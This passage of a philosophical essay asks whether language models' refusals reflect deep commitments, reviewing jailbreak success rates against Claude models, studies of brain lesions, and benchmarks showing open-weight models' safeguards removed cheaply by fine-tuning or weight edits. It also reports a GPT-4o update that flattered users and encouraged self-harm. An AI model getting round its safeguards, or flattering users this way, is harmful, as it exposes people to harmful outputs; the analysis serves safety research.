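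Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three of Anthropic's Claude models through an API. Automated attackers tried to get each model to answer 7,826 harmful requests. They tried each request with two attacks, a single persuasive appeal and one that adapted to the model's replies, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

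| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success among answered attempts, adaptive attacks | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Success among answered attempts, single appeals | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

In the first row, Fable 5 ranks as the most robust by a wide margin, and its successor, Fable 5.1, ranks as the least. Fable 5 returned nothing to almost half of the attempts, however, and an empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco distinguishes refusing often from being robust. When the models did answer, adaptive attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at nearly the same rate, so most of Fable 5's advantage against those attacks came from answering less often. Its advantage against single appeals didn't shrink when only answered attempts were counted.

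The distinction is useful, but the figures for answered attempts should be read with care. The three rates cover different sets of requests because the models did not all answer the same attempts. If Fable 5 did not answer blatant requests, its rate would cover only the better disguised ones and look worse than it should. Declining a harmful request is also what the commitment calls for. From outside an API, it is hard to tell whether an empty reply comes from the model or from a separate filter.

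Other features of the study make the ranking uncertain. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may account for part of Fable 5.1's worse result. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges have to agree. If one judge is enough, Opus 4.8 does worst, at 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 does best however many are required. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale.

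The study also tested inputs that give the model no reason to comply. Fixed disguises, such as encoded text, succeeded in only 0.17% of Franco's attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The attacks that worked mostly reframed the request in ordinary language, so most of the failures are hard to dismiss as disruptions comparable to a seizure in a person. But the study didn't include strings of meaningless characters found by automated search, so it doesn't show that disruptive inputs have stopped working.

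Whether an 8% attack success rate makes a commitment shallow depends on the threshold one chooses. Refusals held in more than nine out of ten attempts by a determined attacker, which is a better record than many human promises have, though an attacker may need only one success. The averages also hide large differences between subjects, so a model's commitment may be much deeper in one area than in another. On cybersecurity, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. On crime and economic harm, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 13.52%.

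Some instability appears even when the input doesn't change. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times each, with little randomness in word choice. The models gave inconsistent answers to over half of the questions on a subjective task, but were highly consistent on mathematics.

This is weak evidence against the idea that models have stable values, because the subjective task was to predict which emoji went with a tweet, which has little to do with values, and both models are now old. A model also counts as inconsistent on a question if it gives the same answer four times out of five, even though it clearly favours that answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tended to return to a favourite answer, often a wrong one. They call this tendency "rigidity" and describe it as resistance to correction, though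 a model can repeat a mistake without resisting someone who points it out.

Their larger survey, which put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, suggests that the models' answers are stable overall. They treated each model's answers as a spread of values instead of a single point, and compared the spreads with survey data from about 95,000 people. The models clustered tightly, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national group of people did. Individual answers can evidently fluctuate while the overall pattern remains stable. This would be little reassurance about refusals, since one harmful answer can do damage however the model responds on average.

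Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models' preferences are coherent. They took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, then had models choose between every version and each of 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the less desirable one before it. If a model's rates run 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90%, it fails because of the drop from 50% to 48%.

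GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of comparisons when it answered without reasoning and 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. Ajayi and colleagues call the measure deliberately unforgiving, and it uses choices between arbitrary statements, so a model could do badly on it and still never help forge a passport. The improvement with reasoning is encouraging for anyone who wants commitments to respond to reasons, but step-by-step reasoning made the models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test follow values less often.

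## The comparison with brain lesions and human values

People can lose commitments without being argued or tempted out of them. A brain tumour or a blow to the head can make a considerate man callous. His family will usually say that the damage changed him, and they are much less likely to say that his earlier kindness was superficial. Someone who thinks that a weight edit is little evidence of a commitment's depth can argue by analogy from such cases, as in the reconstruction below.

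1. Brain damage can change a person's moral conduct.
2. We don't infer from such a change that the person's earlier values were shallow.
3. Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights is like brain damage in the respects that matter here.
4. So we shouldn't infer from the edit that the model's earlier commitment was shallow.

The second premise appeals to a habit of judgement that people don't apply to everything affecting the brain. If a man insults his brother-in-law after six glasses of wine, some of the family will decide that he has finally said what he thinks, presumably because they believe that drink loosens restraint and leaves the rest of a person unchanged. Someone who calls a model's commitment shallow can say that a weight edit is more like the wine than the tumour. So it helps to know what brain damage does to people's values.

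### What damage to the frontal lobes changes

Most of the evidence concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people who had suffered damage to both sides of this region as adults, four from burst aneurysms and two from tumour surgery. They compared them with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

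Every participant answered yes or no to 50 questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal", meaning they involved direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The patients differed from the other groups on only some of the 21 personal questions. On eight of them, almost everyone in the comparison groups said no. One of the eight was whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and all the patients also said no. On the 13 harder questions, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people, the patients said yes more often than healthy people, with an odds ratio of 4.70. If healthy people approved of an action 30% of the time, that ratio would mean the patients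 approved of it about 67% of the time.

So these patients still objected to killing, and did so as firmly as anyone when nothing weighed against the objection. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, but lacked the emotional reaction that normally settles a conflict between the two.

Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, found an even narrower change. They compared nine patients, five of them from the earlier study, with seven people who had other brain damage and eight healthy people. Participants read stories that varied in whether a character meant to do harm and whether the character caused it, then rated the character's action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The groups gave similar ratings to successful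 attempts to harm, accidents and harmless acts, but the patients were more lenient about failed attempts, such as a poisoning that didn't work. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents that hurt someone.

These are judgements about imaginary cases, whereas the first premise is about conduct. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a 2008 review, notes that nobody knows what the patients would do if they faced such dilemmas in real life. It also reports that in a bargaining game for real money, they were more likely than other people to reject unfair offers, which someone calculating outcomes unemotionally wouldn't do.

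Some evidence concerns conduct. Relatives and clinicians described moderate or severe personality changes in all nine patients in the 2010 study. Young and colleagues say that people with this damage commonly know social and moral rules but fail to apply them in daily life. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), 25 patients chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. They exerted less force for the other person than either of the two comparison groups, which were 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Damage towards the middle of the region made people less helpful, while damage towards the side made them more helpful than patients with damage elsewhere.

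*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024) tested 23 people with damage in various parts of the brain on a task in which people tend to stick with a chosen goal even after switching would be better. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) predicted less of this tendency. These were only goals in a task, but the result is a reminder that a mechanism for sticking to things can keep people in bad choices as well as good ones, so losing it isn't purely a moral loss.

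The region also affects political judgement. When 102 people with penetrating head injuries and 31 healthy people rated 75 political statements, ventromedial damage was associated with rating the statements as less radical than usual. The damage may not have changed people's own politics, since someone can come to see an opinion as less extreme without agreeing with it more.

Frontotemporal dementia comes closer to the loss of a commitment. It destroys tissue gradually, and one form mainly affects behaviour. According to *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review from 2026, people with this form have less empathy and are less sensitive to guilt, and their moral judgement is especially impaired in low-conflict cases. The patients with ventromedial damage still got those cases right.

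### Damage in childhood and in other regions

Frontal damage very early in life seems to do more harm than damage in adulthood. Two young adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes, but both stole, lied and threatened or attacked people. Unlike people injured as adults, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. A later study of early damage had similar results. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, from the University of Iowa, reports that one participant thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss.

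Few people have such injuries, so the comparison is tentative. If it holds, adults who are injured keep much of what they learned beforehand because their values had already spread into knowledge and habits that the injury didn't damage. This is roughly what we would expect of a deep value, if "deep" means having reach.

The most selective damage in this literature comes from a genetic disorder. Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, studied five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, which had calcified the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides of the brain and left the rest intact. They gave the patients and 11 matched healthy people the 50 questions that Koenigs and colleagues had used.

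The five people with brain damage answered the non-moral questions much as the others did, but they said yes 61 percentage points less often to questions about sacrificing someone to save others. All the healthy participants would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but none of the participants with brain damage would. All but one of the healthy participants would sacrifice one person in a vaccine trial to save millions, and again none of those with brain damage would. Utrecht University's *People with damage to small area of the brain lack willingness* reports that those with brain damage told the researchers the decision to sacrifice a life was "too painful".

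If we measured depth only by counting refusals, these five people would have a very deep commitment against killing, since they refused even when millions of lives were at stake. They may have had one, but it would be odd to think that calcium deposits in the amygdala had deepened it. The result fits better with judging depth by whether a commitment responds to reasons. However, the study can't show what the disease changed in any one person, because it compares two groups and nobody tested the five before the damage.

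Most people give less to others the more socially distant they are. In a second study of five people with this disease, *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) report that giving fell off more steeply in these five. Empathy, personality and social network size did not explain the difference. The researchers had predicted that the basolateral amygdala would adjust how generous people are towards particular others without being necessary for generosity itself.

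Damage to the hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, also makes people less willing to harm one person to save others. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) describes this as strikingly opposite to the effect of ventromedial prefrontal damage. The same judgement therefore depends on several regions, and damage can shift it in either direction.

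Researchers can also briefly disrupt moral judgement in healthy people. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) applied magnetic pulses to a region involved in thinking about other people's intentions. These pulses made participants judge failed attempts at harm as more permissible than pulses to another part of the brain did. It would be strange to conclude that the participants' usual disapproval of attempted murder was shallow. The pulses resemble suppressing a model's refusals while it runs more than they resemble a weight edit, because they disrupt the brain only temporarily.

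These studies support the first premise, but the effects they report are less dramatic than the analogy requires. Brain damage changed how people resolved certain conflicts or how hard they worked for others. None of the studies describes an injury that completely removed one commitment and left the rest of the person unchanged.

### Knowing what is right without being moved by it

Neurologists have used the term "acquired sociopathy" for adults who behaved well before a brain injury and irresponsibly after it, though they can still say what is right. In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies used such patients to argue against motivational internalism. This is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, at least a little, even if fear or laziness outweighs that motivation.

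Roskies argued that people with ventromedial damage make ordinary moral judgements, since they reason about moral problems much as other people do. But they seem to lack the motivation that normally goes with those judgements. Their conduct suggests this, as does the absence of the usual faint sweating when they look at emotionally charged pictures. If she is right, a person can make a moral judgement without being moved by it. An internalist could retreat to the claim that moral judgements motivate rational people. Roskies thought this claim would have little content unless the internalist could explain what "rational" means without mentioning moral motivation.

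Michael Cholbi replied that we judge what people believe partly by what they do, so a patient's words aren't enough to show that he holds a moral belief. Roskies answered that the patients had learned moral language normally before their injuries and still used it correctly. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine distinguished judging a case described in a clinic from judging, in a real situation, that one must act now. A patient might be good at the first and hardly ever do the second, and then he wouldn't be a counterexample to internalism. They also stressed that these patients make many kinds of poor decisions, including ones that hurt only themselves. Michael Smith defended the version of internalism that covers only rational agents.

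The experiments with moral dilemmas, which are later than Roskies's paper, slightly weaken one of her premises because they show that the patients' judgements aren't ordinary in every case. A missing skin response is also rather indirect evidence of missing motivation. Her critics don't have a decisive case either, since the patients judged most of the scenarios as other people did.

The dispute bears on models whose harm judgements survive although they no longer refuse. On Roskies's view, such a model could still judge a request to be wrong but lack any inclination to act on that judgement. A strict internalist would say that it no longer really makes the judgement. They disagree about what is left after the damage, but both can accept that the patient was once moved by moral considerations like anyone else. Neither position gives a reason to think that this earlier motivation was shallow,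 which lends some support to the second premise.

### Differences of risk and differences of depth

The third premise, that a weight edit is relevantly like brain damage, is harder to defend. People can edit a model with open weights in private and put a thousand copies of it to work, whereas nobody can copy a person with brain damage. This difference matters more than any other to someone deciding whether to publish a model.

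How easily a commitment can be removed affects its dependability rather than its depth. If someone invented a cheap device that could cause ventromedial damage from across a street, banks could no longer count on an honest guard to stay honest, but the guard's honesty would be no shallower than before.

Another difference is that brain injuries aren't targeted, while someone editing a model's weights looks for a change that removes refusals and does as little other damage as possible. So the wide damage that injuries cause is weak evidence that human values are hard to remove cleanly. If surgeons could try thousands of tiny lesions on copies of the same brain, they might find one that removed a man's honesty and little else.

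Whether they would find one does bear on depth for people who think a deep commitment must be integrated with the rest of the agent. They can say that the injured man lost so much else along with his earlier values that we don't call those values shallow. People with ventromedial damage do lose a great deal. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) lists trouble recognising fear and disgust in faces, trouble hearing emotion in voices, and a weaker bodily response to other people's pain. On this view, a clean weight edit shows that a model's refusals lacked the many ties to other capacities that the injury revealed in the man's kindness.

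This is a good objection, but the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Researchers often call a weight edit clean because the model still does well on tests of ability. By that standard, ventromedial damage is fairly clean too. The six patients in Koenigs and colleagues' study had IQs between 84 and 143, and nearly all their other cognitive test scores were normal. We know the damage was broader because relatives reported on the patients' empathy and guilt, and researchers measured their emotional responses. Most edited models haven't been examined this way, and those in Fafuła's study turned out to be more optimistic than the originals.

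### A perfectly precise surgeon

Brain lesions are messy, so suppose a surgeon could remove exactly one value. Ruth is a nurse who has told patients the truth for twenty years, and once lost a promotion for it. The surgeon operates on her for ten minutes while she sleeps. The next day she lies to a patient as soon as it is convenient, but she is otherwise the same person, with the same memories, sense of humor and affection for her children.

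Most people would probably still say that Ruth's honesty had been deep. If so, the messiness of real injuries isn't what stops us from calling an injured person's values shallow, and removing a value cleanly isn't enough to show that it was shallow.

Someone who thinks that deep values are integrated can reply that the story isn't possible as told. Ruth's honesty included her contempt for a colleague who lied, her pride in having lost the promotion, and her habit of checking a chart before she reassured anyone. If the surgeon left all of that in place, he only stopped her honesty from controlling what she says and didn't remove it. If he took it all away, Ruth isn't the same in every other way.

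The reply shows that "everything else" is vague, but clean removal still doesn't imply that a value was shallow. If the surgeon leaves the contempt and the pride, and Ruth is horrified to hear herself lie, then much of the value has survived, and we learn only that its link to her speech was easy to cut. If he instead removes everything connected with honesty and leaves her humour and her memory for faces, the operation is clean in the sense that matters to the people around her, but he had to remove a lot because her honesty had affected a lot. We could have learned how much it affected by watching her before the operation.

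A more serious problem is that the story gives us twenty years of evidence before the surgeon arrives. We already believe that Ruth's honesty was deep, so the operation has to overturn a well-supported opinion. We usually know much less about a model. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a surgeon or an editor could cleanly remove 30% of deep commitments and 90% of shallow ones. If we start out 95% sure that Ruth's honesty is deep, learning that it can be cleanly removed should leave us 86% sure:

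0.95 × 0.3 / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.86

If we start out only 50% sure that a model's commitment is deep, the same discovery should bring us down to 25%:

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

So it can be reasonable to keep a high opinion of Ruth but lower our opinion of the model on the same evidence. The analogy still refutes the claim that clean removal proves a commitment is shallow, but not the weaker claim that clean removal is some evidence of shallowness.

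That weaker claim depends on whether shallow commitments are easier to remove cleanly than deep ones. If the two percentages in the example were equal, the discovery would not be evidence of shallowness in either case. Nobody knows the percentages for people, because no surgeon can do the operation. For models, researchers could estimate them by agreeing on another measure of depth, such as reach, and comparing how cleanly they can edit out commitments that score high and low on it. Without such a comparison, an editor's success with one model is hard to interpret.

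### Ann, Beth and the history of a value

One might also object that the analogy fails because a value's depth comes from its history, and models don't have such a history. Ruth presumably became honest through her upbringing, a few lies she regretted and a good deal of thought, whereas a model's refusals may come from a few weeks of training.

Mele's story of Ann and Beth, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is a way to test this. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too, and she publishes less. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers study Ann and, without Beth's knowledge, give Beth similar values. Beth wakes up with Ann's priorities and, on reflection, endorses them completely.

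Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous with respect to her devotion to philosophy and Beth isn't, although they are now alike in the relevant ways. They differ in how they came to have their values, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise what she cares about. Mele's view is disputed by philosophers who think that only an agent's present structure matters, some of whom accept that Beth is as autonomous as Ann.

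Autonomy isn't the same as depth, but suppose history matters for depth in the same way, so that Ann's devotion is deep and Beth's is shallow. Removability doesn't distinguish them, because the brainwashers could remove Ann's devotion as quickly as Beth's, with the same equipment. Someone who wants to call a model's commitment shallow because of how it arose can argue that from the training alone, without editing any weights.

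To give Beth her new priorities, the brainwashers also had to remove her old ones, including whatever made her leave the office at five. They succeeded in one night, but it doesn't follow that Beth had never cared much about the things she used to go home to. We regard the brainwashing as an assault partly because we assume she did care about them.

It isn't clear whether a model after safety training is more like Ann or Beth. The training happens without the model's agreement, which makes it look like brainwashing. But children don't agree to their upbringing either, and a base model may have no settled values for the training to override. A model that could assess arguments about its commitments and revise those commitments in response would be more like Ann, however it was trained. The examples used in ordinary safety training don't obviously give a model that ability, though adding reasoning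 about why a request is harmful might help.

### Damaged language models and patients with aphasia

Research on language suggests caution about inferring that, if patients with ventromedial damage know the rules but don't follow them, the same may be true of an edited model that complies with harmful requests. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, deliberately damaged language models and compared the results with aphasia, the loss of language abilities that often follows a stroke.

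The researchers used five models with about a billion weights each. In each test, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero, then gave the model short language tasks. This produced 112,426 outputs. For comparison, they took 6,000 samples of human speech from a research archive, 1,000 from each of five diagnostic groups and 1,000 from people without aphasia. Another language model checked all the texts for the same list of symptoms.

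All the listed symptoms appeared in the models' outputs, but in very different proportions from the human samples. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs. Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the outputs. The models got stuck in repetition much more often, in 43.4% of outputs compared with 10.9% of human samples.

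The symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech specialists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people but only three in models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 matched a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did. Studies led by Chengcheng Wang (2025) and Yifan Wang (2026) had reported that damaged models reproduce human types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblance when they looked for it, but much larger differences across all the symptoms together.

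They didn't study values, and their random damage is far cruder than an edit designed to remove refusals. The scoring also depended on a language model, although a different scorer gave broadly similar results. Still, language is what these models learn from people most directly, and even there, symptoms with the same name weren't accompanied by the same other symptoms in models and patients. It would therefore be risky to assume that an edited model has kept what a patient kept because both have lost similar things. Researchers have to test the model itself to learn, for instance, whether it still warns people about dangers.

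The mismatch weakens the main argument less, because that argument needs only the general point that removing something by outside intervention doesn't show it was shallow. But the study gives another reason not to treat lesions and edits as interchangeable. Damaging a single layer of a model with seven billion weights produced no detectable symptoms. Yet a small, well-chosen edit can remove most refusals from models of that size, so a model's resistance to random damage is weak evidence of its resistance to targeted edits.

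## Resistance to weight edits as the standard for open models

Targeted edits matter most for open models, because anyone can copy such a model, change the copy and pass it on. The best argument for judging how deep a commitment is by how well it resists edits starts from this fact. Most of its premises come from researchers who study open models, but the step from "easy to remove" to "shallow" is again partly a reconstruction.

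Developers train a model to refuse requests about weapons to protect people from the few users who want weapons, and those users are also the ones with a reason to remove the refusals. If the weights are public, one of these users can download the model, remove the refusals and get an answer to the same request. A commitment that an easy edit removes therefore fails in the cases it was meant for. The same argument from purpose supports the input standard. Just as the gambler's promise had to withstand the invitations and bad weeks he would face, a public model's commitment has to withstand editing because the model will face people who can edit it.

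According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of 16 unsolved problems, a developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the chance to correct mistakes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, likewise says that open models "come with no undo button". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights and people download them more than three million times a month.

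Closed models have weaknesses too, but their developers can patch them, which nobody can do for every copy of an open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, used hundreds of universal jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

Even if most people wouldn't know how to edit a model, a determined user only has to find one that someone else has edited. The review reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Making another can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing.

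How much an edit lowers the overall refusal rate depends on how many harmful requests go to edited copies. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 97% of harmful requests as published and 10% after an edit. If only 5% of harmful requests went to edited copies, the overall refusal rate would still be about 93%. But people with harmful requests look for edited copies, and if 80% of the requests went there, the rate would be about 27%. The original refusals would still stop someone who asks on impulse and gives up, but not a determined user.

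### How much tampering current models withstand

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some meant to imitate harmless fine-tuning. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a model scored high only if its answers to harmful requests were compliant, specific and convincing.

For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers looked for the most harmful result, much as a determined attacker would. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, they got a version of Qwen3-8B that seemed very harmful, but its test score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would be of little use to a criminal even if it rarely refused.

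Each of the 21 models failed against at least one kind of tampering, which raised its harmfulness above 0.74 while leaving most of its ability intact. For undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90, and the averages across the malicious kinds of tampering were between 0.82 and 0.85, so an attacker wouldn't have had to search long for one that worked. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after it, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

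The test included base models, which gives a rough idea of how much difference post-training makes after someone tampers with the weights. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions were slightly more harmful than the base versions because they refused about as often but gave better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the chat versions were somewhat less harmful. Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base model, because it refused more and its answers were worse. The score therefore depends on both how often a model refuses and how good its answers are, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a commitment was easier to remove.

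Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with defences, and these generally did little better than the original. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering it scored only about 0.18 on the ability test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

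Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The results were better when they weakened one attack and tuned two of the defences against it. One defence then cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. Against the same attack at full strength, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with either defence. Current defences seem to provide some resistance to edits, but only against fairly weak attempts.

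These results are limited evidence about weight edits. Eight of the nine kinds of tampering involve fine-tuning, and the ninth disturbs a model's activations while it runs, so the benchmark bears less directly on edits like the one in the 2024 finding. Training on harmful examples may teach a model a new habit as well as remove an old one. Nearly all the models were small, but size didn't seem to help in a brief test of larger ones, where a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion version.

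These figures also can't be fairly compared with Franco's jailbreak rates for the Claude models, because Franco averaged over every attempt, whereas the benchmark uses only the worst version found of each model. Input robustness would look worse too if a tester counted only the most successful jailbreak.

Good results for a new defence deserve some suspicion. Papers on defences often claim that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to the review, when other teams test these claims, the best defences last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose much of their knowledge and fluency. Even resistance to thousands of steps may offer little protection, since an attacker might complete them in minutes for tens of dollars. With enough data and training, anyone can undo the safeguards of any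 model, so defenders can only hope to make the work laborious. A different approach, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, has lasted longer.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well open models resist tampering. The review covers the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open models released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with results from tests in which the developer tampered with the model. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends evaluating open models under malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate their worst-case behaviour rigorously.

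By the edit standard, the refusals of all these models are shallow, so the standard is a poor guide to choosing between them. It can still help someone decide whether to publish a model, though refusals aren't the only consideration. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a 2024 US government report that found the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and open models also make much independent research possible.

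### Between closed and open

The case for the edit standard depends on the weights being open to change by anyone and impossible to take back. For many models, only part of this is true.

A provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers change the weights but keeps the altered model on its own servers. It can inspect the training data, test the result and close a customer's account. It can also use defences that act during or after fine-tuning, which don't work for open models because they require the provider to control the process. Researchers have found ways to get harmful training data past a provider's inspection. Still, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, removing safeguards takes far fewer resources when the weights are public, and is irreversible only in that case.

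Accidents may affect more people than attacks do. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a closed model on its booking records, and this happens to weaken the model's refusals. Its customers are now using a model that the provider may never have tested, and the provider's published refusal rates were measured on a different set of weights.

Theft gives a few people an unrestricted copy, or gives one to everyone if the thief posts it online. A company can't recall a stolen copy any more than a published one. So edit resistance has some value even in a closed model, in case its security fails.

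Developers can also open a model in stages. They might give it to a small group of testers first, or let users run most of the layers while keeping the rest on a server. The review warns that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and that nobody knows much about how the difficulty grows with model size.

Attempts to save money can also make a model refuse less. Companies often store weights less precisely to reduce the memory a model needs, and the review lists this among the changes that can impair safety. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) found that running a recurrent model, which applies the same block of weights several times, for fewer repetitions weakens its refusals more than its abilities. The number of repetitions is neither an input nor a weight, so neither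 standard currently covers it. Either side could require a commitment to withstand changes to such settings, but a company using the model would still need to know which settings the testers had used.

### The same weights before and after publication

Suppose a company offers a model on Monday through an API, where users can vary only the inputs, and publishes the same weights on Tuesday. By Wednesday, someone has posted an edited copy that refuses nothing. Did the original model's commitment become shallower on Tuesday, even though its weights did not change?

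Mistral did something close to this in October 2026. In *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 October that the company had opened its trillion-weight Large 4 model to API users. Stanciuc reported the release of the weights on 29 October, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Mistral had trained the published version for three weeks longer than the preview. The company reports that the published version refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, slightly more than the preview did. That figure comes from prompts, and it should apply to any unedited copy, wherever it runs, but it can't be used to predict what an edited copy will do.

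In the imaginary case, the model doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday, so if the depth of its commitment changes, that depth isn't a property of the model.

This doesn't refute the edit standard in its simplest form. An edit that would remove the refusals on Tuesday would also have removed them on Monday, if somebody with access had made it. Someone who equates depth with edit resistance can therefore say that the commitment was shallow on both days. But they then lose the argument that made the standard attractive, that anyone can change public weights, because on Monday nobody outside the company could change them. To keep that argument, they have to say that the commitment was deep on Monday, when outsiders could change only the inputs, and that publishing the weights made it shallow.

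Some people may accept this. They think depth, like robustness, is relative to the perturbations that can occur, so whether a commitment is deep should change when those perturbations do. Many ordinary properties also depend on circumstances. A key stops being able to open a front door when the owner changes the lock, even though the key is the same. Similarly, Hájek's match is disposed to light in a kitchen but not in a vacuum. Supporters of the input standard also chose their perturbations partly because inputs are what a model is normally exposed to.

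The definition of robustness supports this reply less than it seems to. Robustness is defined relative to a stated set of perturbations, and whether a model withstands them doesn't depend on who can carry them out. A windowpane that would survive a tennis ball but not a brick is no stronger on a street with no bricks. The relative view replaces the stated set with whatever perturbations are possible at the time, which has some odd results.

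By this standard, a closed model's commitments would become shallower if a thief secretly copied its weights, even though the company's customers would go on using exactly the same model. If the police then destroyed the only stolen copy, the commitments would become deep again. A provider could also deepen a model's commitments by limiting each user to five messages a day, since nobody could then wear the model down over a long conversation. Counting such protections as depth is like crediting Lewis's Willie with his big brother's strength.

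In all these cases, the change is in the model's dependability, or how far an outsider can count on its behaviour, given who can do what to it. Publishing the weights reduces dependability a great deal. If we also call this a loss of depth, we can no longer easily say that people could rely on a commitment before publication and can't rely on the same commitment afterwards.

A foundation two metres deep may be deep enough on firm ground but not on sand. A builder has to take the ground into account, although the foundation is two metres deep either way. Similarly, the relative view makes good sense as an account of whether a commitment is deep enough for a particular setting, and for a public download the answer depends largely on edit resistance. The view makes less sense as an account of how deep the commitment is.

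The thought experiment does not rule out the view that edit resistance is a fixed property of the weights and that a commitment's depth consists in this resistance. But dependability explains the practical worry about open models, so the view needs other support, such as the premise that deep commitments are integrated or permanent.

### Relying on a stated commitment

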